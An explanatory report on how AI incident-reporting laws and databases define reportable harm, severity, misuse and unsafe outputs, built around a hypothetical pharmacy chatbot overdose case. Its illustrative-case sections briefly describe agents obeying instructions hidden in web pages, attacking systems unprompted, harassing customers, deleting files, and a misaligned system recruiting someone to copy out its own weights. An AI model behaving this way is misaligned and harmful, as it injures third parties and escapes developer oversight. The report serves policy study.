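# Reportable AI harm: how incident-reporting rules treat misuse, unsafe outputs and severity

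## What must be true before a developer has to report an incident?

AI incident reporting means telling an authority, usually a public one, that an AI system has contributed to harm or, under some rules, nearly did. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have worked under incident-reporting systems for decades, but the duty is new for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as drafting letters and answering medical questions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that only China and the European Union had made such reporting compulsory as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to report any "critical safety incident".

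The case for mandatory reporting is that it narrows a gap in knowledge between AI companies and governments. As Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, companies understand their technology and its risks far better than governments do, and they may be reluctant to disclose what goes wrong. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting from the ongoing exchange of safety information among companies and from the work of containing an incident in progress. A report goes one way, from the company to the authority, after a specific event that meets set criteria. Those criteria together make up the reporting trigger, and most of the dispute about AI incident reporting concerns them.

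In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chatbot built on another company's model. A woman who has missed two doses of her blood thinner asks how to catch up, and the chatbot's answer is to take three tablets at once. She takes them, bleeds internally, and spends four nights in hospital. Does anyone have to report this to the government?

### Who can see the harm

The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the company that built the model and placed it on the market. The pharmacy is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service. The woman is both the user and the victim. In other cases these are often different people, as when a swindler uses a model to write messages that cheat a stranger out of her savings.

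The developer, the pharmacy, the woman and her doctors each know a different part of what happened. The developer may have all or part of the conversation, but its logs don't show that she went to hospital. Large developers screen prompts and outputs with automated classifiers and later check stored logs with slower tools, but these look mainly for content that is harmful on its face or breaks the company's rules, so they may miss a polite, wrong answer about tablets. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes the same problem with AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Many companies monitor what they run but may not see the effects further downstream. The pharmacy knows what its chatbot was for and will probably receive the complaint. The woman knows what she read and what she took. Her doctors know about the bleeding but may never ask about a chatbot.

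*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor can see every sign of harm. It cites an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those failures happened inside the companies' own services, where monitoring should be at its best, so harm outside them is presumably harder to detect.

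In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had gone to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. If AI users behave the same way, the pharmacy will hear about a problem first, and the developer will hear about it secondhand or not at all. Public databases of AI incidents do not solve this problem because they hold only what someone has published or volunteered, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes.

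Legal duties to report normally fall on businesses. In many industries, users and members of the public can report incidents but rarely have to, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Partly for this reason, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed running mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting side by side. Without a similar arrangement, the people who know about an incident can easily be different from those who must report it.

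### Incident, near miss and hazard

The original story, with the hospital stay, describes an incident. If a pharmacist had noticed the woman counting out three tablets and stopped her, the event would have been a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. If nobody had yet asked the question, but the model would give the same answer to anyone who did, there would be only a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm.

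Sources define AI incidents differently. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow, classifies events by whether harm has happened. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes misuse, so the definition applies whether or not the user intended harm. An event that "could plausibly" lead to such harm is a hazard, a category that also includes near misses. The OECD's public monitor of AI news applied this distinction in its June 2026 entry *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). OpenAI had limited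 access to three new models at the government's request, and the monitor classified the event as a hazard because nobody had been harmed.

Wei and Heim, by contrast, count near misses as incidents. They define an incident as any event that did or could have caused harm, and a hazard as a property of the system before anything has happened. They separate the two because hazards are found through testing, including "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, while incidents are noticed through their effects, often by quite different people.

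Legislators have mostly required reports only when an incident has caused actual harm. This greatly affects how much an authority learns. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents (in their wider sense of the term) had caused no harm and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. Nobody has shown that AI incidents follow the same proportions. If they come close, a rule limited to serious harm would miss most of the evidence, and a rule covering every near miss could produce more reports than an agency can read.

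### What the reports are for

Which of those errors is worse depends on why the authority wants the reports. Governments and researchers have four purposes in mind, and these favor different reporting triggers.

One purpose of incident reporting is early warning. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has urged the UK government to ensure it learns of novel AI harms through an established reporting process rather than from the news. A warning is most useful before harm occurs, so this purpose favours requiring reports even when no one has been harmed. Public health has a similar rule for smallpox, which countries must report under the World Health Organization's regulations even if there is only a single case. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as its model for the most dangerous AI events.

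When incident reports are meant for emergency response, they must arrive quickly but need very little detail. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes a system of this kind, through which a state tracks threats from AI and acts to neutralise them. For this purpose, developers should have to report a danger that someone can still stop. The woman's bleeding is a matter for her doctors, but if the chatbot is still giving other customers the same answer, that is a minor emergency and should be reported.

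If the goal is to learn from incidents, the best trigger is a broad one that includes near misses, with relaxed deadlines and no penalties. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) credits reporting with major safety gains in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, because it helped industry and regulators spot recurring risks. Accountability instead requires harm that has actually occurred, a company that answers for it, and a penalty for failing to report. There is some evidence that mandatory reporting works. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because they deterred careless practice.

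Wei and Heim find that few incident-reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability, since people who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. Sidhu and colleagues see no consensus on what AI incident reports are supposed to do. The Frontier Model Forum proposes a narrow, precise duty to report serious events, with voluntary channels for near misses and early signals. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would have to file the reports and so have an obvious interest in a short list of reportable events, but the worry that a longer list would create noise is fair. The voluntary half of the proposal is weaker, because as of May 2026 the Forum's own channel had run only among its member companies, and the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

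### The six conditions

A law puts its purpose into practice by setting conditions for when a developer must report an incident. These conditions differ between statutes, but nearly all of them fall into six types, and the woman's case can be tested against each in turn.

First, the law has to cover the company. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the state's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest foundation models. If the pharmacy's chatbot runs on a small firm's model, SB 53 doesn't require that firm to report the incident, whatever happened to the patient. The EU's duties also apply only to certain providers and systems. This example assumes that the developer is large and that both laws apply to it.

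The event must also be of a kind that the rule lists. Some rules list security events, in which an outsider attacks the system, and others list safety events, in which the system harms an outsider. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) observes that the two need different information. The EU AI Act covers any "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to one of four sorts of harm, so the dosage advice can qualify. It doesn't qualify under the three American state laws, which list four events: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) that ends in injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that ends in injury, and a model's deception of its own developer.

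It is hard to list the conditions that make an incident reportable. Congress passed a reporting law for cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

There must also be a causal link between the AI and the harm. Gomez and colleagues use the ordinary test of whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Here the answer looks fairly clear, provided that a record of the conversation survives and the woman did what the AI told her. It is less clear if she had also misread the leaflet in the box. The fact that she swallowed the tablets herself need not rule out a causal link under the EU Act, which covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly".

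Severity is the condition that draws the most attention. The EU Act sets the threshold at death or "serious harm to a person's health". Most people would consider four nights in hospital with internal bleeding serious, but perhaps not one night under observation, and Gomez and colleagues object that developers have no measurable standard for telling the two apart. The state laws define catastrophic risk exactly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but this excludes almost all incidents. The EU's rules for computer failures in finance, which Gomez and colleagues recommend as a middle way, use several lower thresholds at once, including 100,000 affected clients and a loss above €100,000.

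Another difficulty is deciding whether to assess harms separately or together. If four hundred customers each had a nosebleed, a rule that assesses each event separately might never require a report. The OECD definition includes a "series of events" partly so that small harms can add up to a serious one.

The company also has to know about the incident. Statutes tend to express this condition only through when the reporting clock starts, so it is easy to overlook. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an Australian incident that took place on 18 June 2026, was detected by the developer on 11 August and was disclosed on 24 September. The developer did not know for 54 days that it had anything to report, even though the incident involved an AI agent whose activity a developer could in principle trace. In the pharmacy case, the developer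 has a log that doesn't show the injury, and the hospital knows about the injury but doesn't have the log. Unless the woman, her lawyer or the pharmacy writes to the developer, the duty may never arise. The condition also gives companies an incentive not to look for harm, because they will then have less to report.

The deadline is a different kind of condition because it determines how much the company must have worked out by a given day. The EU Act allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other cases, so the hospital stay would fall under the fifteen-day limit. California also allows fifteen days, but only 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules, lists New York's deadline as 72 hours. The Frontier Model Forum complains that short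 deadlines can assume an analysis of causes that nobody has had time to do. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that the company send a brief first notice, then correct and complete it later.

A developer has to report an incident only when all the conditions are met, which is much of the reason present law is narrow. The woman's case meets almost every condition in the Californian rules. The developer is large enough, the advice caused the bleeding, she was badly hurt, and her lawyer may even have written to the company. But the rules cover only certain listed kinds of event, and mistaken medical advice is not on the list. Lowering the threshold from 50 casualties to one would not change this, because the threshold applies only to harm from listed conduct by a model.

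Gomez and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran ten documented incidents, and variations they devised on them, through their own sequence of gates. The gates are meant to identify events that need an international response, not to test a company's legal duty, but the logic is similar. Five of the ten incidents reached the highest level, two produced a lower alert and three were excluded. One of those three, which concerned military targeting by AI, was excluded at the scope gate, before the amount of harm was considered.

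Arnold and Llerena, writing about a real breach in July 2026, criticise the state laws for making a basic report depend on "complex, highly contested, fact-dependent conditions" that must all be met at once. Often only an investigation could establish whether an event shows increased risk or whether a model really deceived anyone, and the report was supposed to start that investigation. The objection is stronger against conditions like these, which require interpretation, than against plain factual ones, such as whether a patient went to hospital. The laws also need some conditions, or the authority would receive more reports than it could handle.

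Even a plain condition can exempt more incidents than its drafters intended. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, reasonably assuming that a thief could not read it. Companies then did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

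## What separates misuse from an unsafe output?

The woman who took three blood-thinner tablets wanted to follow her treatment. Suppose another customer had asked the pharmacy's chatbot the same question in order to make a relative ill, and the same answer had led to the same injury. Most people would call the poisoning misuse, but they would blame the woman's overdose on an unsafe output, meaning harmful content, advice or decisions that a model produces for someone who was not trying to harm others.

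Whether an event is classed as misuse or an unsafe output matters because a reporting law can cover one and leave out the other. Lawyers and safety researchers distinguish the two in at least five ways: by the user's intent, by the system's intended purpose, by whether the harm was foreseeable, by whether a safeguard failed, and by who took the last harmful step. The same event is often misuse by one of these criteria and an unsafe output by another.

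### Intent and intended purpose

The most familiar way to separate misuse from an unsafe output is by intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, groups risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. A mistake is harm the system did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) likewise sorts harm by AI agents according to whether the operator was benign or malicious.

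The poisoner intends harm and the patient does not, so the two cases call for different remedies. Banning the poisoner's account, for example, does not give the patient a correct dose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) pairs intentional harm with measures such as customer identity checks and stronger security, and unintentional harm with analysis of what failed.

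But a developer has to guess at intent from text. People lie about why they are asking, and even an honest account may not show whether a use counts as misuse. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a model that he is researching AI liability, discusses with it how a model might answer a depressed person, and later uses what he learned to end his own life. He told no lies and did not want to harm anyone else. It seems wrong to call him a misuser, as we would a swindler, yet the model gave no bad advice.

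The system's intended purpose is easier to check, because it is a fact about the product. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compiles 9,001 AI incidents, and its coding rules rely on intended purpose. Harm falls within a system's purpose if people were using the system for what it is evidently for, and counts as misuse if someone was using it for something else, whether or not the system made an error. The pharmacy's chatbot existed to answer questions about medicines, so the woman's overdose falls within its purpose.

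The criterion suits a product with one job better than it suits a general-purpose model. Writing a love letter and writing the opening message of a romance scam are both ordinary writing. There is also the matter of who states the purpose, which is usually the provider. If the pharmacy's terms of service had forbidden questions about doses, a strict reading would turn the injured woman into a misuser. (EU law partly closes this escape with its category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse".)

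### Foreseeability, safeguards and the last step

Foreseeability comes from the law of negligence, under which people are liable for harm they carelessly cause only if harm of that sort was reasonably foreseeable. The test is good at excluding freak accidents, but in other cases the answer depends heavily on how one describes the event. Abungu (2026) observes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that an injured person will describe the risk in general terms, while the defendant will point to the particular chain of events. For example, anyone could foresee that a medical chatbot would sometimes get a dose wrong, but not that it would tell a particular woman to take three tablets.

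Abungu wants American courts to take the general view of foreseeability when autonomous agents injure people, and to treat misalignment, malfunction and misuse as foreseeable categories of harm. Abungu argues that developers chose designs that are hard to interpret and predict, and should not benefit from that choice in court. The argument is reasonable, but if courts accept it, foreseeability no longer separates misuse from malfunction or misalignment. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that general foreseeability helps to show that somebody owed a duty of care, but does not divide the fault between user and developer. Foreseeability would work even less well as a condition for reporting, because an authority most needs to hear about the incidents that nobody foresaw.

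It is more practical to ask whether a safeguard failed. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting what an agent may do. The developer holds most of the evidence about them and does not have to establish anyone's intent. But this test does not separate misuse from unsafe outputs, because the same filter might have stopped both the poisoner and the patient from getting the answer. It also rewards developers that build no safeguards, since they have none that can fail. A rule could avoid this by comparing the product with the safeguards it should have had, but that would bring back the argument about fault.

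Misuse could also be identified by who took the last harmful step, which seems the easiest fact to establish. When a model only produces text, that is always a person, because someone has to act on the text. This criterion correctly holds the swindler responsible for sending the message, but it also holds the woman responsible because she swallowed the tablets herself. Applied consistently, it would treat most harm from chatbot advice as the victim's own doing.

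With agents the problem is reversed, because the agent may take the last step even when a person ordered it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge such cases. About 160 online participants read versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and causes financial losses. Only the choices that led to the hacking differed between versions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the outcome.

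| Who chose what | User's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| The user chose the goal and ordered the hacking | 82 | 62 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

Participants' causal judgments depended on who had chosen the harmful means, and whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. In a further experiment that included the developer, participants judged the developer highly causal too, which lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. One fictional bank theft is not enough to determine where a legislature should draw a line, but the results suggest that a rule based only on the last step would strike many people as wrong.

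### Three tests of cause

Whichever label an event gets, someone has to decide whether the model contributed to the harm. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) thinks legal scholars have largely avoided causation because it is hard to tell whether AI caused a given accident. A rule can use one of three tests for this contribution.

Under the but-for test, a model causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The patient's overdose meets this test, but the test works badly when several sources offer the same help. If three rival chatbots would all have answered the poisoner, the developer of the one that did can truthfully say that the relative would have fallen ill anyway.

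A test of material contribution avoids this result. The test is met if the model's help added more than trivially to the harm, even if the harm might have happened some other way. California's courts use the related phrase "substantial factor". But there is no standard way to measure "more than trivially", so a company and a regulator can disagree about it indefinitely.

The remaining test measures uplift, the help the model gave beyond what was already available from textbooks, search engines or other models. Let p₀ be the chance that an attempt succeeds with those other sources alone, and p₁ the chance that it succeeds with the model as well. Uplift is p₁ − p₀. Of the attempts that succeed with the model, a share (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ would have failed without it, assuming the model never causes an attempt to fail that would otherwise have worked. If a court requires but-for causation to be more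 likely than not, that share must exceed one half, which means the model must more than double the chance of success.

The but-for test and uplift can rank the same two cases differently, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model raises a weapons plot's chance of success from 2% to 5%. The uplift is only three percentage points, but 60% of the successful plots would have failed without the model, so the but-for test is met. Suppose the model also raises a fraud's chance of success from 60% to 90%. The uplift is thirty points, but only a third of the successful frauds depended on the model, so the but-for test fails. A court deciding one victim's claim needs to know the share of successes that depended on the model. A regulator measuring how much extra harm the model causes needs the uplift, the number of attempts and the damage each one does.

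Uplift also depends on what competitors release. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to more developers. As they do, p₀ rises and each model's uplift shrinks, even though the harm is no smaller. p₀ can also only be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened in a real crime without the chatbot.

Negligence law adds a step, because the victim must show that the developer's carelessness, as well as the model, caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the victim must show that running it would have made a difference. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. A reporting rule can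 omit this step, as the OECD and EU definitions do.

### When a crime breaks the chain

The but-for test counts even remote causes of a harm. The robbers could not have got away without their car, but nobody blames the carmaker for the robbery. Lawyers limit the test with the idea of a superseding cause, a later act that relieves the earlier party of responsibility. Robertson, in *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, says people ordinarily want to hold the mugger responsible and leave alone the more remote defendant who was merely negligent.

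The common law once automatically treated a crime as a superseding cause, and New York still starts close to that position. An intentional crime there generally ends the earlier party's liability unless it was a normal or foreseeable consequence of the situation that party created. The New York Appellate Digest (2018) describes a case in which a woman looking after a five-year-old girl went to bed and left the girl with a teenage neighbour, who killed her. He had watched the girl more than ten times before without incident.

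California puts the burden of proof on the defendant. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction, requires a defendant to prove that someone else committed a crime or intentional wrong after the defendant's own conduct. The defendant must also prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that another person would be likely to exploit the situation to commit this type of act. The notes to the instruction quote a rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, that a crime does not break the chain of causation if its likelihood is what made the earlier conduct negligent. For example, a caretaker hired to keep burglars out can't use a burglary as a defense.

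AI developers can hardly call severe misuse unforeseeable, since, as Ramakrishnan notes, it is among the main risks they have publicly pledged to reduce. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer that blames a user for getting past its safeguards would have to prove who the user was, that the user did get past them, and possibly that the safeguards were good enough. *Operational Agency* (2026) accepts that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but adds that the developer may still share liability for carelessly making a tool so easy to exploit.

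The defence is stronger when the wrongdoer contributed more to the harm. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) describes someone who gives a model a general script of abuse and connects the model to social media to bully large numbers of vulnerable people. A court might well treat that person as the superseding cause. That ruling would decide only who is liable, and the authority could still learn something from a report about how the model behaved.

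### Six illustrative cases

The cases in this table are illustrations, not accounts of real events.

| Case | Who meant harm to others? | Did a safeguard fail? | Who took the last harmful step? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets past safeguards and obtains weapons help | The user | Yes | The user | Misuse and safeguard failure |
| A chatbot encourages a distressed user towards self-harm | Nobody | Yes, or it was missing | The user | Unsafe output |
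| An agent obeys instructions that a third party hid in a web page | The third party | Yes | The agent | Misuse and safeguard failure |
| An agent attacks a system without being told to | Nobody | Yes, or it was missing | The agent | Autonomous action |
| Someone strips the safeguards from a downloadable model and uses it to do harm | That person | Disputed | That person | Misuse |
| A user commits fraud with accurate, harmless-looking text | The user | Usually not | The user | Misuse |

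In the weapons case, intent, purpose and the last step all point to misuse. But a safeguard the developer had built against this kind of request also failed. The case is therefore both misuse and a safeguard failure, regardless of how much the model helped. If the model only repeated a textbook, the uplift was close to zero, but the next person to get past the same safeguard may ask for something that no textbook contains.

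The distressed user meant no harm to anyone else and was using the chatbot for conversation, as intended. This is an unsafe output because the harm came from what the model said, even though the user took the final action. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone, at least where a chatbot actively encourages suicide. Cause is harder to establish. If the user was already ill, the record may not show whether the harm would have happened without the conversation.

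A rule based only on the user's intent fails when an attacker uses hidden instructions, because the user is innocent and the attacker never opened an account. Allmendinger and colleagues deal with this by recording whether the misuse came from the deployer, the user or a third party. Such an attack is also a security incident, which Wei and Heim exclude from their study of safety reporting, though they concede that security and safety incidents can be related. When an agent follows hidden instructions, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* traces the mistake to earlier causes in the system's design and in the material the agent could reach. Better filtering of inputs, or blocking sites known to carry malicious text, might prevent it.

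An AI agent's unprompted attack on a system needs a separate class, autonomous action, which covers harmful acts that no person instructed an agent to carry out. The attack isn't misuse because no person wanted it, and it isn't an unsafe output because the agent harmed a stranger directly, rather than through someone who acted on its bad advice.

Some cases are hard to place in that class. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes an agent that a company tells to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing customers. This is also autonomous action, because the agent chose harmful means to a harmless goal set by the company, though a broad instruction such as "resolve all complaints" would put some of the blame on the company. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real cases of AI systems pursuing hidden aims, notes that when a coding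 agent deletes files, it may be pursuing its own goal or may have misunderstood. The study classes unclear cases as ordinary error. For reporting, it seems better to ask whether anyone instructed the act, which is often clear from the logs, than to ask what the agent was trying to achieve.

A developer cannot expect to be excused just because no person was to blame. California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

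The most contested case is harm from a model whose safeguards someone has removed. That person clearly misused the model, and the safeguards were gone before the harm began, so in a narrow sense they did not fail. But the developer published the model's weights knowing that people could alter them. Ramakrishnan would not normally hold a developer liable for what others do to its model, and gives the example of a university that carelessly retrains one to diagnose rare diseases. That seems right when the developer had no reason for suspicion, but less convincing when the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is dangerous without them.

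Developers can log how a model is used when it runs on their own servers, but if a criminal runs it on their own computer, victims may struggle to prove which model was used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to release models that people can run themselves, which is riskier.

In the fraud case, the model worked as intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes models that fail at something people want from models that succeed at something people do not want. Writing accurate text for a swindler falls in the second group. A filter that blocked the swindler's polite business letter would also have to block everyone else's. Other frauds, such as a faked video of a real executive, do contain something a safeguard could detect, so the label "fraud" alone does not show whether a safeguard failed.

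### Should misuse be kept apart?

The main argument for separating misuse is that the developer did not cause it. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. It would be absurd to make the developer pay merely because its model taught programming well. American courts have similarly held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid licences. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, goes further, arguing that liability should attach only to specific applications, never to the base model. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for misuse indefensible, but accepts that liability without fault would have a drawback. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used dosage information for self-harm would make its model refuse too many honest questions.

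A reporting law that covered all misuse would have a milder version of the same problem. The authority would receive thousands of reports about scam letters, which would contain a lot of information about fraud but very little about AI models.

The opposing argument is that successful misuse is evidence of a failed safeguard. Developers already reason this way in their own tests. Shah and colleagues recommend that a company try to misuse its own model, without doing real harm, and strengthen its safeguards if the testers succeed. If a tester's success is evidence of a weakness, a criminal's seems to be as well. It is arguably better evidence, because the criminal had a real motive and no inside knowledge. The argument is persuasive for the weapons case and for hidden instructions, but weak for the fraudster's letter, which no reasonable safeguard would have stopped.

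Much of the disagreement comes from treating a report as a finding of fault. If a developer did not cause a crime, that is a good reason not to make it pay damages, but it should still report that a criminal has defeated one of its safeguards. Companies have reason to be cautious, since a report can become evidence in a lawsuit. If the law exempts misuse from reporting, they will be tempted to use that label whenever a user behaved badly. A reporting form could reduce the temptation by including separate questions about whether a person meant harm and whether a safeguard failed. Shah and colleagues say that their own categories overlap, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company. A form that allowed only one cause would leave out either the system's misalignment or the person's malice.

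## How do databases and taxonomies classify AI harm?

Public databases of AI incidents already sort harm by cause, type and severity, so they show how the categories on a reporting form might work in practice. Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database or to AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and editors review submissions before publishing them. The OECD's monitor instead uses language models to pick incidents out of clusters of news stories. In mid-2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 14,530 events in the OECD's monitor.

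### Three definitions of an incident

The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Its editors therefore don't have to establish that the AI caused the harm, or even that any harm occurred. Sidhu and colleagues compare this definition with AIAAIC's, which requires a sudden event that has become public and "causes or potentially causes harm". Both definitions include near misses, whereas the OECD counts them as hazards. Hazards make up more than a third of the events in the OECD's monitor.

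These differences affect what each collection includes. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found an AIAAIC entry about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures and another about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. They conclude that the journal entry does not meet the OECD's definition and that the Adobe entry may count, depending on the definition.

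The OECD also defines a serious AI incident, which involves more severe forms of the same four kinds of harm as an ordinary AI incident. Perset and Aranda word these harms as follows.

| Harm to | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | "injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people" | Death, or "serious harm to the health of a person" or group |
| Infrastructure | "disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure" | "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the same kind |
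| Rights | "violations of human rights", or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | A "serious violation" or "serious breach" of the same rights and laws |
| Property and surroundings | "harm to property, communities or the environment" | "serious harm to property, communities or the environment" |

The types of harm are broad. Health includes mental health, rights include a person's reputation, and property includes money. Whether a harm counts as a serious incident therefore depends mostly on how "serious" is interpreted, which the OECD leaves to each jurisdiction. Infrastructure is the exception, because the disruption must also be irreversible. Read literally, that would exclude a two-day power cut that engineers repaired. An AI disaster ranks above a serious incident. It disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.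 The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident uses wording similar to the OECD's.

### Taxonomies of cause

The simplest scheme has three classes: attacks on an AI system, misuse that causes intentional harm, and accidents that cause unintentional harm. It appears in slides about the AI Incident Database that are hosted by NIST, the US standards agency. When an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, the incident is both an attack and misuse, because someone attacked the agent in order to misuse it.

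The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's records. The initiative's causal taxonomy has three fields, explained on the database's website. "Entity" is the main cause: an AI, a human or something else. "Intent" is whether the harm was an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. "Timing" is whether the harm arose before or after deployment. Someone applying the taxonomy would probably classify the pharmacy customer's overdose as AI, unintentional and post-deployment, and the deliberate poisoning as human, intentional and post-deployment.

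The taxonomy separates those two cases well, but "intentional" does not always mean that a user had bad intentions. It also covers a system that its developer built to deceive people. An agent that hacks a bank because its user asked for money is harder to place, since the hacking was an expected step towards a goal but no person asked for it. Other collections would probably not help much with such a case, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) finds that the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker have no explicit field for how an agent's failure came about.

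Engineers may find the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy more useful. Coders record what the system was for (such as face recognition), which technology it used (such as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models), and what went wrong technically (such as biased data). They mark each label as "known" or "potential", a sensible precaution when the source is a newspaper. But when a swindler uses an AI system to write a convincing letter, there is no technical failure, so coders have little to record. Categories based on technology also go out of date quickly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list drawn up before transformers would now put most incidents under "other".

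The OECD's own reporting form allows for several causes at once. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, reduced 88 possible criteria to 29, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity, type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident. For that last item, the submitter can choose any number of these options:

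- direct cause, as when a self-driving car misreads a road sign and crashes;
- contributing factor, where the AI played a secondary part;
- failure to act, as when a fraud detector misses suspicious transactions;
- overreliance and intentional misuse;
- human error by a developer, operator or user;
- failure to comply with legal frameworks.

The fourth option combines overreliance with intentional misuse, which are very different. The OECD's examples include a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. The pharmacy customer trusted the chatbot too much and the poisoner exploited it, but someone filling in the form could tick "direct cause" and this option for both cases. A separate question about "unintended/wrongful" use could tell them apart, but it is optional. An authority that adopts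 the form could easily fix this by splitting the option in two.

### Taxonomies of harm and severity

CSET's AI Harm Framework separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur later. Coders then choose a category, such as physical health, financial loss or human rights. Applying the framework by hand is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that only 214 of the database's incidents had CSET classifications at the time.

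MIT's other taxonomy sorts incidents into seven domains:

1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The fourth and seventh domains are causes rather than harms, although Sidhu and colleagues describe this as a taxonomy of harm. A fabricated video of a politician could go under misinformation because of its effect or under malicious actors because of its maker. The tracker assigns one domain to each incident, so the choice changes the statistics. The MIT team has suggested instead scoring how relevant every domain is to each incident, which would avoid some of the problem.

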